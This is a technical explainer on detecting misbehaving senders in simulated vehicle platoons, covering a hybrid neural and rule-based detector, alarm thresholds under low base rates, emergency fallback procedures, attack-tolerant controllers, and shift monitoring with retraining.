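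The program calculates confidence from the winning label's ten scores, whose average is m. It uses Student's t-distribution to estimate the probability that the true mean lies within 10% of m, then multiplies m by that probability. If m is 0.90 and the scores have a standard deviation of 0.10, then t = 0.09 × √10/0.10 = 2.85. The probability is about 98%, and the confidence is 0.90 × 0.98 = 0.88. With an average of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.30, the confidence is about 0.27.

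This measures how much the ten passes agree, but they can agree on a wrong label in unfamiliar traffic because all their weights come from the same city data. Running ten passes on each message also takes time. At ten messages a second, each sender requires 100 passes a second, compared with two in the first detector, and this increase outweighs the savings from the smaller network.

The rules' confidence is highest when their average score is far from the limit of 1/N. It is 1 when the score is below 1/(2N) or above 1/N + ½(1 − 1/N). It is lowest at the limit, where it appears to be 1/N in the published graph.

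The fusion rule adds the two confidences, counting a misbehavior verdict as positive and a genuine one as negative. A total of zero or more triggers an alarm. If one half produces no verdict, its confidence counts as zero. As written, the formula would also trigger an alarm when neither half produces a verdict, as with the first message from a new sender, so the program presumably handles that case separately.

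### One message worked through

Suppose a platoon car drives at a steady 100 km/h and correctly reports its position as 100.0 m. A tenth of a second later it should report 102.8 m, but the reported position has frozen at 100.0 m. The reported speed and acceleration are still correct. Assume only the first three checks run, so N is 3.

1. The jerk and speed errors are zero, so both scores are 0.
2. The position error is 2.8 m, all of the expected movement, so the score is 1.
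3. The average is 1/3, exactly the limit. The rules output "misbehavior" with their lowest confidence, about 0.33.
4. The network receives position changes of 2.8, 5.6, 8.3 and 8.3 m, which look almost genuine. Suppose it outputs "genuine" with a confidence of 0.88.
5. The total is 0.33 − 0.88 = −0.55, so there is no alarm.

The next message repeats 100.0 m, and the rules give the same result. The network now receives 2.8, 5.6, 5.6 and 5.6 m. If it outputs "constant position" with a confidence of 0.27, the total is 0.33 + 0.27 = 0.60, and the alarm goes off one message late.

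The network's outputs in this example are invented, but Ghiro and colleagues found that constant position often took two false messages to detect. They suggest that the first message still passed the position check. The frozen position would have to be nearly right at first for that to happen, since a car at this speed covers the 0.83 m tolerance in 0.03 s. Another possible explanation is that a single failed check gives low confidence.

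The opposite case, in which an attacker's values agree with each other, is more worrying because the rules output "genuine" with a confidence of 1. The network can then trigger an alarm only if its own confidence is also 1, because anything lower leaves the total below zero. On an unfamiliar road, the network's confidence may well fall, and the rules would overrule its correct alarms about attacks that use consistent values, such as data replay.

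The rules are not trained, but they also depend on the message rate. For a city car at 50 km/h and 1 Hz, the position score stays at 0 for errors up to 2.8 m. For the platoon car, the limit is only 0.56 m, so ordinary satellite positioning errors could make it fail the check. A driver who brakes hard can also change the acceleration by 2 m/s² within 0.1 s, enough to produce the highest jerk score. Ghiro and colleagues expected the rules to work better at 10 Hz because predictions over shorter times are more accurate. That is true of clean simulated data, and the platoon leader's gentle speed cycle has a jerk of at most 0.55 m/s³.

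### Offline results

On VeReMi, with all four checks, the two halves and their combination performed as follows:

| Detector | Genuine messages flagged | Misbehavior missed | Data replay missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 1.0% | 0.95% | 6.3% |
| Rules | 9.5% | 13.6% | Not given |
| Hybrid | 0.0% | 0.86% | 6.2% |

The misses for the network and the hybrid are averages over the eight types. The hybrid almost eliminates false alarms but catches hardly any additional attacks. This fits the fusion rule, in which a confident "genuine" verdict from the rules overrides nearly every alarm from the network.

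A false alarm rate that rounds to 0.0% could still be just under 0.05%. At ten decisions a second, that would be up to 18 false alarms an hour from one sender.

The smaller network is about as good as the first one at binary detection but slightly worse at identifying the eight types, which it gets right 92.9% of the time on average, compared with 94.4%. The hybrid's confusion matrix seems to show almost perfect type classification, but the fusion rule only outputs "genuine" or "misbehavior", so the matrix probably counts every detected attack as correctly classified. The network alone labeled 13.8% of constant-position windows as eventual stops.

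The offline test may also have included training data. The evaluation program runs on a chosen fraction of VeReMi, according to *Hybrid (AI + Rule based) Misbehavior Detection System (MDS) for Plexe*, the University of Brescia's guide to the code. The guide lists no step that excludes the windows used for training.

### Run-time results

Ghiro and colleagues ran the hybrid in platoons of four cars on a simulated highway and repeated each experiment 100 times. Some platoons drove alone, and others drove among nine cars that also sent messages. The surrounding traffic had no evident effect on collision rates.

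The constant position, random position and eventual stop attacks caused a collision in every run without the defense and in none with it. Position offsets and the two speed attacks caused no collisions even without the defense. The two replay attacks caused collisions in some runs without the defense and in far fewer with it, but the hybrid still missed some of these attacks.

Most detections came with the first false message. The network usually recognized the two replay attacks at the fifth, when the window contained only replayed data and no longer included the jump at the start of the attack. In those windows, the network must have recognized something other than the jump.

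When the attacker was one of the surrounding cars, the hybrid detected disruptive attacks in 98.33% of runs and data replay in 98.56%. The first detector detected about 84% of replay attacks in its second campaign. These replay results aren't directly comparable, because a surrounding car moves relative to the platoon and may replay data from cars that drive differently.

### What caused the improvement

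The preprint's reaction times are not evidence that the physical checks or the new network helped. It reports that the average fell from 0.5 s to about 0.1 s, but 0.5 s is the length of the first detector's window. Franceschini and colleagues measured an average reaction time close to 0.25 s for that detector, so the improvement is about 0.15 s. Sliding windows alone should save more than that, 0.2 s on average.

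The group changed the network, the acceleration input, the windows and the decision rule together, and reported no live results for the network or the rules alone. It also reported no live false alarm rate or type accuracy, so it is unclear whether false alarms stayed as rare as they were offline or whether type classification recovered on the highway.

Separating the causes would take eight versions of the detector, one for each combination of old or new network, jumping or sliding windows, and rules or no rules. Testing each version 100 times on each of the eight types would take 6,400 runs, fewer than the first campaign ran with its defense on. The code already has a setting for the window style.

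It is also unclear whether the live and offline detectors were the same. The offline results include the check on the sender's distance, but Ghiro and colleagues state that they left radio checks out of the live version to allow a fair comparison with the offline one. The University of Brescia's code guide describes an optional extra check, apparently this one, for the offline program but not for the platoon simulations. If the live version had only three checks, the offline and live results come from different detectors. The distance check matters most when an eventual stop is already under way. The sender then reports a constant position and zero speed, which are consistent with each other, and offline the rules detected the contradiction only through the growing distance to the receiver.

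## Setting the alarm threshold and the vehicle's response

With any detector, a team has to decide how much evidence a car needs before it leaves the platoon. That depends partly on how common misbehavior is on real roads. A team can't estimate that rate from VeReMi, because its 30% share of misbehaving cars is a setting of the simulation.

### How many alarms are true

The share of senders that misbehave is the base rate. For a base rate m, a recall r and a false alarm rate f, the share of alarms that are true is

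r·m / (r·m + f·(1 − m))

The Brescia detector had a recall of 98% in its live runs. Those runs produced no false alarms, so the calculation below uses the offline false-alarm rate of 1.1%.

| Base rate | True alarms per million windows | False alarms per million windows | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (balanced training data) | 784,000 | 2,200 | 99.7% |
| 30% (VeReMi) | 294,000 | 7,700 | 97% |
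| 1 in 1,000 | 980 | 10,989 | 8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 98 | 10,999 | 0.9% |

The detector is equally good in all four rows. In the last row, a car that left the platoon at every alarm would leave about 112 times because of an honest sender for each time it left because of a misbehaving one.

Raising recall from 98% to 100% would increase the share of alarms that are true only from 0.88% to 0.90%. For half the alarms to be true at that base rate, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01%, less than a hundredth of its offline value. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about computer networks and concluded that the false alarm rate limits what a detector can achieve. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, found that the field still did not clearly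 understand how low the rate has to be. *Addressing the Pitfalls of Image-Based Structural Health Monitoring* (2024) describes the same fallacy in machine-learning systems that monitor structures.

### Adjusting the scores to a new base rate

The Brescia detector has no threshold to adjust because it picks the label with the highest score. A team could add one by taking q, the sum of the eight misbehavior scores, and raising an alarm only when q exceeds a chosen value.

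The right threshold depends on the base rate because q does too. By Bayes' rule, if the scores are accurate probabilities,

q/(1 − q) = [P(x|misbehavior) / P(x|genuine)] × [m/(1 − m)]

The first factor measures how strongly the window x indicates misbehavior. The second contains the base rate of misbehavior in the training data, which is 80% after balancing. Doubling the genuine windows made them more common than windows of any single misbehavior type, but misbehaving windows together still outnumber genuine ones four to one.

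Replacing the training base rate m with the live one, m′, gives the corrected probability q′:

q′/(1 − q′) = q/(1 − q) × [m′/(1 − m′)] / [m/(1 − m)]

With nine labels, the equivalent step is to multiply each score by its label's live share, divide by that label's training share, and rescale the nine results to add up to 1. This does not require retraining the network.

Suppose q is 0.99, so the odds of misbehavior are 99 to 1. If one live sender in 10,000 misbehaves, the corrected odds are 99 × (1/9,999)/4, or about 0.0025. A window that the network scores as 99% likely to be false then has only about a 0.25% chance of being false.

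A low probability can still justify an alarm if a missed attack is much worse than a false alarm. The car should respond when q′/(1 − q′) exceeds the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss. These are the resulting thresholds for q, with invented costs:

| Live base rate | A miss costs 1,000 times as much | A miss costs the same |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.009 | 0.903 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.976 | 0.999975 |

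With a cost ratio of 1,000, a team that tuned its alarm threshold on VeReMi's traffic would choose 0.009, but it would need 0.976 on the road.

The correction is valid only under label shift, when genuine and false windows each look the same as in training. The move from Luxembourg to the highway changed how both look, so the correction can't account for that change. The correction also requires calibrated scores, so that, for example, about 90% of the windows with a q of 0.9 are false. Calibration is hard to check for extreme scores. If a score of 0.999975 is accurate, only one in 40,000 windows with that score is genuine, so a team would need several hundred thousand of them to find a handful of genuine ones.

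The live base rate is also a guess, and a tenfold error in it makes the corrected odds wrong by a factor of ten. A team with recorded genuine messages from the target road can avoid this guess by setting the threshold from the number of false alarms it can tolerate. For example, if it accepts one false alarm in ten hours of driving with nine neighbors, or 648,000 windows, it can set the threshold just below the highest score in a recording of that size. It then has to check separately how many attacks the detector still catches.

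### What zero false alarms proves

At two windows a second, the offline false alarm rate of 1.1% means about 79 false alarms an hour from each neighbor, or about one every five seconds with nine neighbors. Franceschini considers an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999% necessary for real traffic. If the false alarm rate equals the remaining error, 99.9% accuracy still means about seven false alarms an hour from each neighbor, while 99.999% means about one every 14 hours.

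The live runs had no false alarms, and Franceschini and colleagues claim that their detector always preserves the advantages of platooning. But a test without false alarms can only show that they are rare. If each window independently has a probability p of causing one, the chance of none in n windows is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, the usual 95% upper limit. If the true rate were higher, the test would have had at least a 95% chance of producing a false alarm.

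Franceschini counted 886,956 "messages" before the attacks began, which would make about 177,000 windows. As explained earlier, the number fits a count of windows better, so both readings are worth calculating:

| Meaning of the count | Listening time | Upper limit per neighbor | With nine neighbors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | 25 hours | 0.12 an hour | About one an hour |
| Windows | 123 hours | 0.024 an hour | About one every 4.6 hours |

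At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, at least 85% of alarms would be true if even the weaker limit held on real roads, compared with 0.9% at the offline false-alarm rate. The detector's usefulness in traffic therefore depends largely on whether the live result holds there.

The formula assumes independent windows. The leader's speed cycle kept producing nearly the same 20 windows, so most of them add little information.

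More importantly, every run used the same road and speed pattern. Even if the 12 combinations of platoon size and misbehaving car counted as independent situations, the 95% upper limit on the share of all driving situations with false alarms would be 1 − 0.05^(1/12), or 22%. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 different situations without a false alarm.

A small amount of unfamiliar driving could push false alarms past the limits in the table. Suppose hard braking and merging make up 1% of highway driving, and the detector wrongly flags 10% of the windows in them. Even if it made no mistakes in steady driving, the overall false alarm rate would be 0.1%, or about seven false alarms an hour for each neighbor.

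### Waiting for a second alarm

A common way to reduce false alarms is to wait for more evidence before responding. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyzes waiting-time policies for computer networks, because responding to every signal is costly when attackers are rare, and ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. The simplest such policy for a platoon would be to respond only after two consecutive windows trigger an alarm.

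If errors were independent, requiring two consecutive windows to be flagged would reduce the false alarm rate from 1.1% to 0.012% (0.011²), or from 79 false alarms an hour per neighbor to about 0.9. The chance of detecting an attack at the first opportunity would fall from 98% to 96%, but the detector could still catch a persistent attack in later windows.

In practice, a detector's errors tend to persist from one window to the next. A car mistaken for an "eventual stop" misbehavior because it is standing at a red light will look the same half a second later. If half of all false alarms continued into the next window, waiting for that window before responding would prevent only half of the unnecessary responses.

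The cost is another 0.5 s of delay, which is also the platoon's time headway, the time a follower takes to cover the gap to the car in front. The match matters when an attack hides hard braking. If both cars brake equally hard, the follower needs a gap of at least its speed multiplied by its delay:

| Response | Average delay | Gap needed at 100 km/h | Gap available |
|---|---|---|---|
| First alarming window | 0.25 s | 7 m | About 15 m |
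| Second alarming window | 0.75 s | 21 m | About 15 m |

In this worst case, responding to the first alarm leaves 8 m to spare, and waiting for the second causes a crash. The calculation assumes that the brakes work instantly and that the car in front brakes just as the attack starts. Many attacks are less urgent, but a fixed waiting rule also has to work for attacks this urgent.

Sliding windows would shorten the extra wait to 0.1 s, but consecutive windows would then share four of their five messages, so the second alarm would add much less evidence. A car could also start using radar at the first alarm, since that is easy to reverse, and break up the platoon only at the second. The Brescia group didn't test this.

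### The emergency procedure

In the Brescia simulations, a single alarm breaks up the whole platoon. Franceschini describes the procedure as follows:

1. A car's detector labels a window as misbehavior, or the car receives a message with a warning flag from another platoon member.
2. The car sets the warning flag in its own messages. This alerts cars that don't use the suspect's messages and so can't detect the problem themselves.
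3. It turns on its radar and uses this instead of the received data.
4. It increases its target headway in small steps from 0.5 to 1.2 s. Once the target is reached, it waits until the measured distance has caught up.
5. It switches from CACC to ACC.

The fourth step is gradual because a car only 15 m behind another could brake abruptly if it suddenly tried to keep the larger distance that ACC requires. In a published example with four cars, the leader's reported position freezes at 40 s. The followers widen their gaps from about 15 to 35 m and finish the switch at about 63 s.

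Each car widens its own gap, so the increases add up along the platoon. The last of the four cars falls back 60 m in 23 s, so it averages about 9 km/h less than the leader. In a platoon of 16 cars, the last would have to fall back 300 m. To do that in the same 23 s, it would have to average 47 km/h less than the leader, which would endanger any traffic behind it.

Even if nobody crashes, a false alarm reduces road capacity because the cars leave CACC and widen their gaps. If cars are 4.5 m long, a lane at 100 km/h can carry about 5,100 an hour with 15 m gaps and 2,500 with 35 m gaps. The published procedure has no step that returns the cars to CACC, so they lose the benefits of the platoon for the rest of the trip. Longer platoons also break up more often because any follower can raise a false alarm. At a false alarm rate of 0.001%, a single follower raises one every 14 hours, but the seven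 followers in an eight-car platoon together raise one every two hours.

The warning flag creates another weakness because a car in Franceschini's pseudocode obeys it without checking it. A misbehaving member could therefore break up the platoon with one false warning. Requiring warnings from two cars would prevent this, but often only the car directly behind the attacker processes its messages. Van der Heijden and colleagues agree that the whole platoon should fall back together, because mixing controllers causes its own problems. They also suggest revoking the attacker's certificates, which would limit the harm from an attack to a temporary loss of service.

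ACC may not be a stable fallback either. Van der Heijden and colleagues cite a study in which an ACC controller was string stable at a headway of 2.2 s, nearly twice the 1.2 s used in Brescia. The controllers differ, so this doesn't show that the Brescia fallback is unstable, but a team should test it with a long platoon and hard braking.

### Controllers that tolerate an undetected attack

The emergency procedure protects a car only after an alarm. Van der Heijden and colleagues considered detection alone probably insufficient because their attacks caused so many crashes. Their results also show how much depends on which data a controller uses:

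| Controller | False position | False speed | False acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant spacing | No crashes | Crashes | Crashes |
| Ploeg | No crashes | No crashes | Crashes |
| Consensus | Crashes | No crashes | No crashes |

The consensus controller uses messages from every car in the platoon. It withstood false speeds and accelerations, but it was the only one of the three controllers to use received positions directly.

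Lyons, Boldrer and Ferranti (2024), in *Distributed Attack-Resilient Platooning Against False Data Injection*, designed a controller that should prevent collisions even if nobody ever detects the attack. It calculates the follower's acceleration as the sum of a sensor part and a radio part. The sensor part is

u = −k·e − c·Δv − k·h·(v − v_D)

Here e is how far, in meters, the gap to the car in front falls short of the desired gap d, Δv is how fast the car is closing that gap, v is its speed and v_D is the platoon's intended speed. The constants k, c and h set the strength of the response. Lyons and colleagues choose them so that the car reaches full braking early enough to stop without a collision, even if the car in front makes an emergency stop.

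The radio part adds the acceleration the car in front reports, up to a maximum of k·(αd + h·(v − v_D)), where α is a setting between 0 and 1. It drops to zero when e reaches d − (c/k)·Δv, which means the car is too close for its closing speed. The sensor part then applies full braking whatever the messages contain.

In their simulations, 11 cars drove at 90 km/h with gaps of 6 m. With the attack detector off, every follower received false accelerations for 100 s, and then the leader made an emergency stop. No cars collided in 1,000 runs of each attack type (constant, sinusoidal and random values). A robust controller from earlier work also avoided collisions during the attacks but failed in the emergency stop, which its design didn't allow for. A controller that plans its movements one or two seconds ahead was safe in at most 54% of cases during the stop, depending on its settings and the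 attack.

The attacker could still change the gaps, but with this controller the result is a loss of comfort and efficiency rather than a possible crash. A constant false acceleration a shifts the gap by a/k. With k = 2.457 and a at the car's limit of 4.9 m/s², the shift is 2 m, which is consistent with the smallest gap of 4 m in the runs with constant attacks.

The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

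- **Sensors:** The car can trust its measurements of distance and relative speed.
- **Brakes:** All cars brake equally hard. From 90 km/h, a follower with 10% weaker brakes needs 4.4 m more to stop, most of the 6 m gap. Lyons and colleagues consider equal limits a simplification that others could remove.
- **Lag:** The brakes respond instantly. Every 0.1 s of lag could use up another 2.5 m.
- **Attack:** The attacker falsifies the acceleration that the controller uses. False positions and speeds have no effect because the sensors supply these values.

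Short gaps also require a very sensitive controller. With c = 8.69, a closing speed of only 0.9 m/s at the desired gap triggers full braking. An error of 0.1 m/s in the measured relative speed would change the requested acceleration by almost 0.9 m/s², so noisy sensors could make the ride uncomfortable.

Lyons and colleagues also tested four small robots driving at about 1 m/s with gaps of 0.5 m. False accelerations caused no collisions, even with the detector off. But the robots couldn't measure relative speed with their own sensors, so they calculated it from speeds sent by radio. The experiment therefore depended on accurate speed messages and didn't fully test a controller that uses only its own sensors.

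A controller like this makes waiting for more evidence much safer. The robots' detector compared the measured relative speed with the relative speed implied by the reported accelerations, and responded only if the difference stayed above a threshold for 0.5 s. It took a few seconds to detect the attack. The affected robot then ignored the false accelerations while the others kept cooperating. The platoon moved the compromised robot to the back, where no other robot used its messages. A false alarm would cause a lane change and a temporary loss of performance rather than the loss of the whole platoon.

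If a miss becomes about as harmful as a false alarm, instead of 1,000 times as harmful, the threshold for q in the earlier example also rises, from 0.976 to 0.999975. The higher threshold would greatly reduce false alarms, but it is suitable only for attacks that the controller can tolerate.

### One response or several

The Brescia procedure needs only binary detection because the cars respond in the same way to every type of misbehavior.

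Tailoring the response to the type of misbehavior could preserve more of the platoon's benefits. If only the position were false, a follower could measure the distance by radar and keep using the reported acceleration, but if the sender replayed another car's data, the follower would have to ignore the whole message. A network that misclassified replay as a false position would leave the follower relying on a false acceleration.

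Suppose a correctly tailored response is one unit better than breaking up the platoon, and a wrongly tailored one is ten units worse. Tailoring is then worthwhile only if the predicted type is right more than 10/11 of the time, about 91%. The offline accuracy of 94% or 95% would just be enough, but the roughly 50% in Franceschini's live runs is far too low.

Base rates also affect which type of misbehavior is most likely. The training data contain equal numbers of each type, but on real roads a frozen satellite position may be much more common than a deliberate replay. Suppose the network assigns a window a probability of 0.6 for eventual stop and 0.4 for constant position, and constant position is ten times as common as eventual stop on the road. The corrected probabilities are 13% for eventual stop and 87% for constant position, so constant position becomes the more likely type. This correction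 requires the same conditions as the binary one, and the rebuilt attacks on the highway don't meet them.

A team could still use the type scores by choosing a milder response only when every dangerous type is very unlikely. If a window had a 70% probability of a harmless speed offset and a 30% probability of a frozen position, the car would break up the platoon. This rule still works if the detector confuses harmless types with each other, but it needs scores that are calibrated on the road where the car is driving.

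## Detecting shift in operation and updating the detector

A team can calibrate the scores for one road, but the car will eventually drive on others. While the car is driving, its software must detect both misbehaving senders and traffic unlike the training data. The Brescia detector detects only misbehavior. It has no label for unfamiliar roads, so it must label strange traffic as either genuine or misbehavior.

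### Why an attack and a new road can look the same

A shift monitor is a separate program that compares live inputs with the training data and raises an alarm when they differ too much. Both attacks and new roads can set it off. Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, tested one on a simulated self-driving car, with lines painted on the road to mislead it. The monitor flagged all 105 drives with painted lines, although the car crashed in only 69 of them.

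Unfamiliar inputs aren't always dangerous. Lin, Dutta and colleagues (*Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, 2025) trained a small network to balance a simulated pole on a cart, then changed the pole's mass. The movements became very different from those in training, but on average the network still kept the pole up. The Brescia detector also kept working on the highway, where every elapsed time was outside the range in its training data.

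Comparing senders with each other and with the car's own radar helps to find the cause of an alarm:

| | Radar agrees with the messages | Radar disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| One sender looks unusual | Unusual but real driving, such as hard braking | Misbehavior or a broken sensor in that car |
| Many senders look unusual | Unfamiliar road or traffic | Disturbed satellite positioning, or a fault in the receiving car |

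If one sender in 1,000 misbehaves, independently of the others, the chance that at least three of nine neighbors misbehave at once is about 1 in 12 million. A simultaneous change in three neighbors therefore probably has a shared cause. An attacker with several valid certificates breaks the independence assumption, because they can pose as several cars.

Boddupalli and Ray argue in *REDEM* that a single attacker is unlikely to manipulate both radio messages and the receiving car's sensors. Radar is therefore a useful check on those messages, but in a platoon it usually covers only the car in front.

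### Distance from the training data

The simplest monitor calculates how far a window x is from the training windows. One option is the average distance to its k nearest neighbors among them. Another is the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for the spread of each input and for correlations between inputs:

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here μ is the mean of the training windows and Σ their covariance matrix. If the 24 inputs are uncorrelated, D² is found by measuring each input's distance from its mean in standard deviations, squaring it, and adding the 24 results. For normally distributed inputs, D² averages 24 and exceeds 43 in 1% of windows.

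This formula would fail on VeReMi's elapsed times because they are the same in every complete window, so their variance is zero and Σ has no inverse. Adding a small constant to the variances makes Σ invertible, but then even a harmless change in message rate produces a very large distance.

The nearest-neighbor method requires the car to store the training data. Cai and Koutsoukos avoided this by training a network to map familiar images close to a fixed point. An image's distance from that point is its score, which took about 2.2 ms to calculate on a desktop computer.

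### A cumulative sum of small changes

One strange window proves little, but a cumulative-sum test (CUSUM) can add up weak evidence over time. For each new value, let z be its distance from the training mean in standard deviations. The test updates

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + z_t − k)

and raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold h. The allowance k makes S shrink during normal operation.

Suppose a monitor learned message intervals from highway traffic at 100 km/h, with a mean of 0.2 s and an invented standard deviation of 0.05 s. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, an interval of 0.3 s gives z = 2 and adds 1.5 to the sum. Under the CAM rules, three events would look like this:

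| Event | Next four intervals | S after each message | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic now flows at 60 km/h | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 s | 1.5, 3.0, 4.5, 6.0 | After 1.2 s |
| A sender's position reading freezes | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 1.0 s | 0, 0, 0, 15.5 | After 1.6 s |
| One message gets lost | 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 s | 3.5, 3.0, 2.5, 2.0 | None |

The test reacts to both slower traffic and a faulty sender. Checking whether the other neighbors' intervals also changed would distinguish the two causes. Detecting shorter intervals requires a second sum that uses −z instead of z.

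Message loss can also cause false alarms. In this example, S exceeds 5 if a second message is lost among the five that follow the first loss. If 1% of messages are lost independently, that happens about nine times an hour for each sender. Raising h to 10 would prevent most of these alarms but delay the alarm for slower traffic to 2.1 s. An attacker can also cause losses on purpose, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Misbehavior Detection Under Partially Observable V2X Data* treats as a way to weaken misbehavior detectors.

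### Conformal p-values

A conformal monitor turns any distance score into a rank. The team sets aside n genuine windows that it didn't use for training and calculates their scores a₁ to aₙ. For a live window with score a,

p = (number of aᵢ ≥ a) / n

If 10 of 1,000 calibration windows score at least as high as the live window, p is 0.01. On familiar traffic, p is 0.01 or lower about 1% of the time. At two windows a second, raising an alarm each time would produce about 72 false alarms an hour for each sender.

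The monitor can instead combine p-values by betting against the assumption that nothing has changed. It starts with a wealth of 1 and multiplies it after each window by ε·p^(ε−1), where ε is between 0 and 1. With ε = 0.5, a p of 0.01 multiplies the wealth by 5 and a p of 1 halves it. If the p-values are independent and uniformly distributed, the factor averages 1, so the bet is fair. The chance that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is then at most α, by Ville's inequality. For α = 1%, the alarm threshold is 100, and three windows in a row with p = 0.01 raise the wealth from 1 to 125.

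Cai and Koutsoukos used this kind of betting in a simulated emergency braking system whose camera network was trained only on light rain. The monitor missed no shifts in 200 drives, 92 of which had heavier rain. Depending on its settings, it raised zero to two false alarms, with an average detection delay of 0.6 to about 1 s. They chose settings that kept the delay short and don't mention using separate drives to choose them, so the results may be slightly optimistic.

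The standard version of Ville's limit requires the scores to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Premise Is the Problem*, tested what happens when consecutive scores share data, using a forecasting task rather than vehicles. Nothing harmful changed in the simulation, and the limit allowed about 3 alarms in 60 runs. There were 2 or 3 alarms when each score used fresh data, but 58 or 59 when neighboring scores shared 95 of their 96 values.

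Consecutive sliding windows in the newer Brescia detector share four of their five messages, so they would violate the same assumption. Monitoring only every fifth window would remove the overlap but not dependence from other sources, such as the platoon leader's repeating speed cycle.

The choice of reference data also causes problems. If the monitor adds live windows to its calibration set, windows from a new road soon make later windows from that road look normal. If the set stays fixed, all p-values depend on the same windows, so the classical proof fails. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) points out this failure and restores the guarantee by calculating the exact distribution of each new rank given the earlier ones.

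A simple bet also detects a shift more slowly after a long normal drive. With ε = 0.5, the logarithm of the wealth falls by about 0.19 per window on familiar traffic. After an hour, the monitor would need about seven minutes of windows with p = 0.01 to recover and raise an alarm. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) addresses cases where a model works normally for a long, unknown period before the shift. Resetting the wealth whenever it falls below 1 would also speed up detection, but Ville's limit would no longer apply.

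### A monitor on a connected-vehicle testbed

Evidence from physical vehicle systems is scarce. In *Self-Adaptive Anomaly Detection with Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback in Connected Vehicles*, Weiß, Prakash and colleagues (2026) ran three monitors on a valet parking system with four small driverless vehicles. The monitors tracked processor and memory use in the central software rather than radio messages. One used a test related to CUSUM, one compared distributions with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic D, and one counted windows with a large Mahalanobis distance. The system raised an alarm only when all three agreed.

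After a real software update, the anomaly detector's F1 score fell from 0.69 to 0.52. The alarm came about 10 minutes after the update, which is fast enough to start retraining, but a car at 100 km/h would have driven about 17 km by then. Retraining raised the score to 0.65 on the new data and left it at 0.69 on the old data.

In the published results, normal operation came close to triggering an alarm. D was 0.1475 before the update, just under the limit of 0.15, and 41% of windows already counted as outliers. The test covered a single update, so it can't show how often the system would raise false alarms. Weiß and colleagues also simulated the operator's feedback with correct labels, whereas real operators make mistakes.

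### Estimating accuracy without labels

The team can't tell from a shift alarm alone whether the detector has become less accurate. If the detector's scores are calibrated, the team can estimate its accuracy by averaging its top score on each input. The team needs this estimate most on a new road, but the network can become overconfident there, which makes the estimate too high.

Another method uses the alarm rate A. With recall r, false alarm rate f and a share m of misbehaving windows, A = r·m + f·(1 − m), so

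m = (A − f) / (r − f)

With r = 98% and f = 1.1%, an alarm rate of 3% implies that about 2% of windows are false and that the detector's accuracy is 98.9%. These estimates assume label shift, in which r and f stay the same. If the new road raised f to 3% and nobody misbehaved, the alarm rate would still be 3%, but the accuracy would be 97%.

*Label-Free Concept Drift Assessment for Reliable AI in Emerging Wireless Applications* (2025) defines concept shift as a change that leaves the distribution of the inputs fixed. No estimate based on inputs alone can therefore detect it, for example when frozen positions take the place of stopped cars.

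A few reliable labels can correct an error rate estimated from the detector's scores. Suppose the scores imply an error rate of 1% on 100,000 windows, but a random sample of 1,000 checked windows has an error rate of 3%. The team should add two percentage points to the estimate. Radar can check some windows from the car in front, but those windows aren't a random sample from all senders.

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) checks whether average loss has risen above its nominal level, so it does not respond to harmless changes in traffic. The average covers all the time since monitoring began, so a late failure raises it only gradually. If the error rate is 1% for ten hours and then rises to 10%, the average takes another 75 minutes to pass 2%.

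### Retraining in the cloud

Once a team knows that accuracy has dropped, it can retrain the detector on data from many cars. Boddupalli, Rao and Ray (2022), in *Resilient Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control for Autonomous Vehicles Using Machine Learning*, designed RACCON for this division of work:

1. A network in the car predicts the acceleration that its CACC controller would normally request.
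2. If the actual request differs too much, the car flags an anomaly. It then estimates the front car's acceleration from radar, and switches to ACC if it finds no safe alternative.
3. The car logs the controller's inputs, the requested acceleration and the anomaly flag.
4. It uploads the log over a trusted connection, for example at the owner's home.
5. The cloud retrains the networks, and the car downloads them with a list of alarm thresholds for different surroundings.

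RACCON learns normal driving, so it needs no attack labels, but its training data must be mostly genuine. The anomaly flag is an unreliable filter for that data. In one highway setting, the accepted thresholds allowed false positives on up to 30% of genuine messages. If the cloud dropped all flagged data, it would lose much of the unusual but genuine driving that it needs to learn a new road, but keeping that data would mean training on attacks as well.

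Boddupalli and colleagues evaluated RACCON in a driving simulator with 24 combinations of road, weather and time of day. They pooled the data before splitting them into training and test sets, so the results don't show how RACCON handles conditions absent from training. They also assume that nobody can corrupt the car's sensors or its uploads.

An attacker could still shape the training data by sending false values too small to trigger an alarm. Suppose the threshold is 0.15 m/s² and each retraining makes the latest attack look normal. After ten updates, a false value that shifts the acceleration by 1.5 m/s² could pass. If attacked cars supplied only 1% of the data and the network learned an average, each update would shift that average by 0.0015 m/s². A flexible network might still learn the false pattern for one road if most of the data from that road came from attacked cars.

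### Federated learning and adaptation in the car

In federated learning, each car trains a copy of the network on its own data and uploads only the new weights. A server combines them as

w = Σ (n_k / n) · w_k

where car k has weights w_k and trained on n_k of the n windows. The driving data stay in the car, but the car must find its own labels, for example from radar checks. If it uses the detector's alarms as labels, it trains the network to repeat its mistakes.

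A single car can have a large effect on this average. If 100 cars have equal amounts of data, an attacker who multiplies a weight change by 100 moves the shared network by the full intended amount. Limiting the size of each change prevents this. Discarding unusual updates also helps, but this could exclude honest cars that are the first to drive on a new kind of road.

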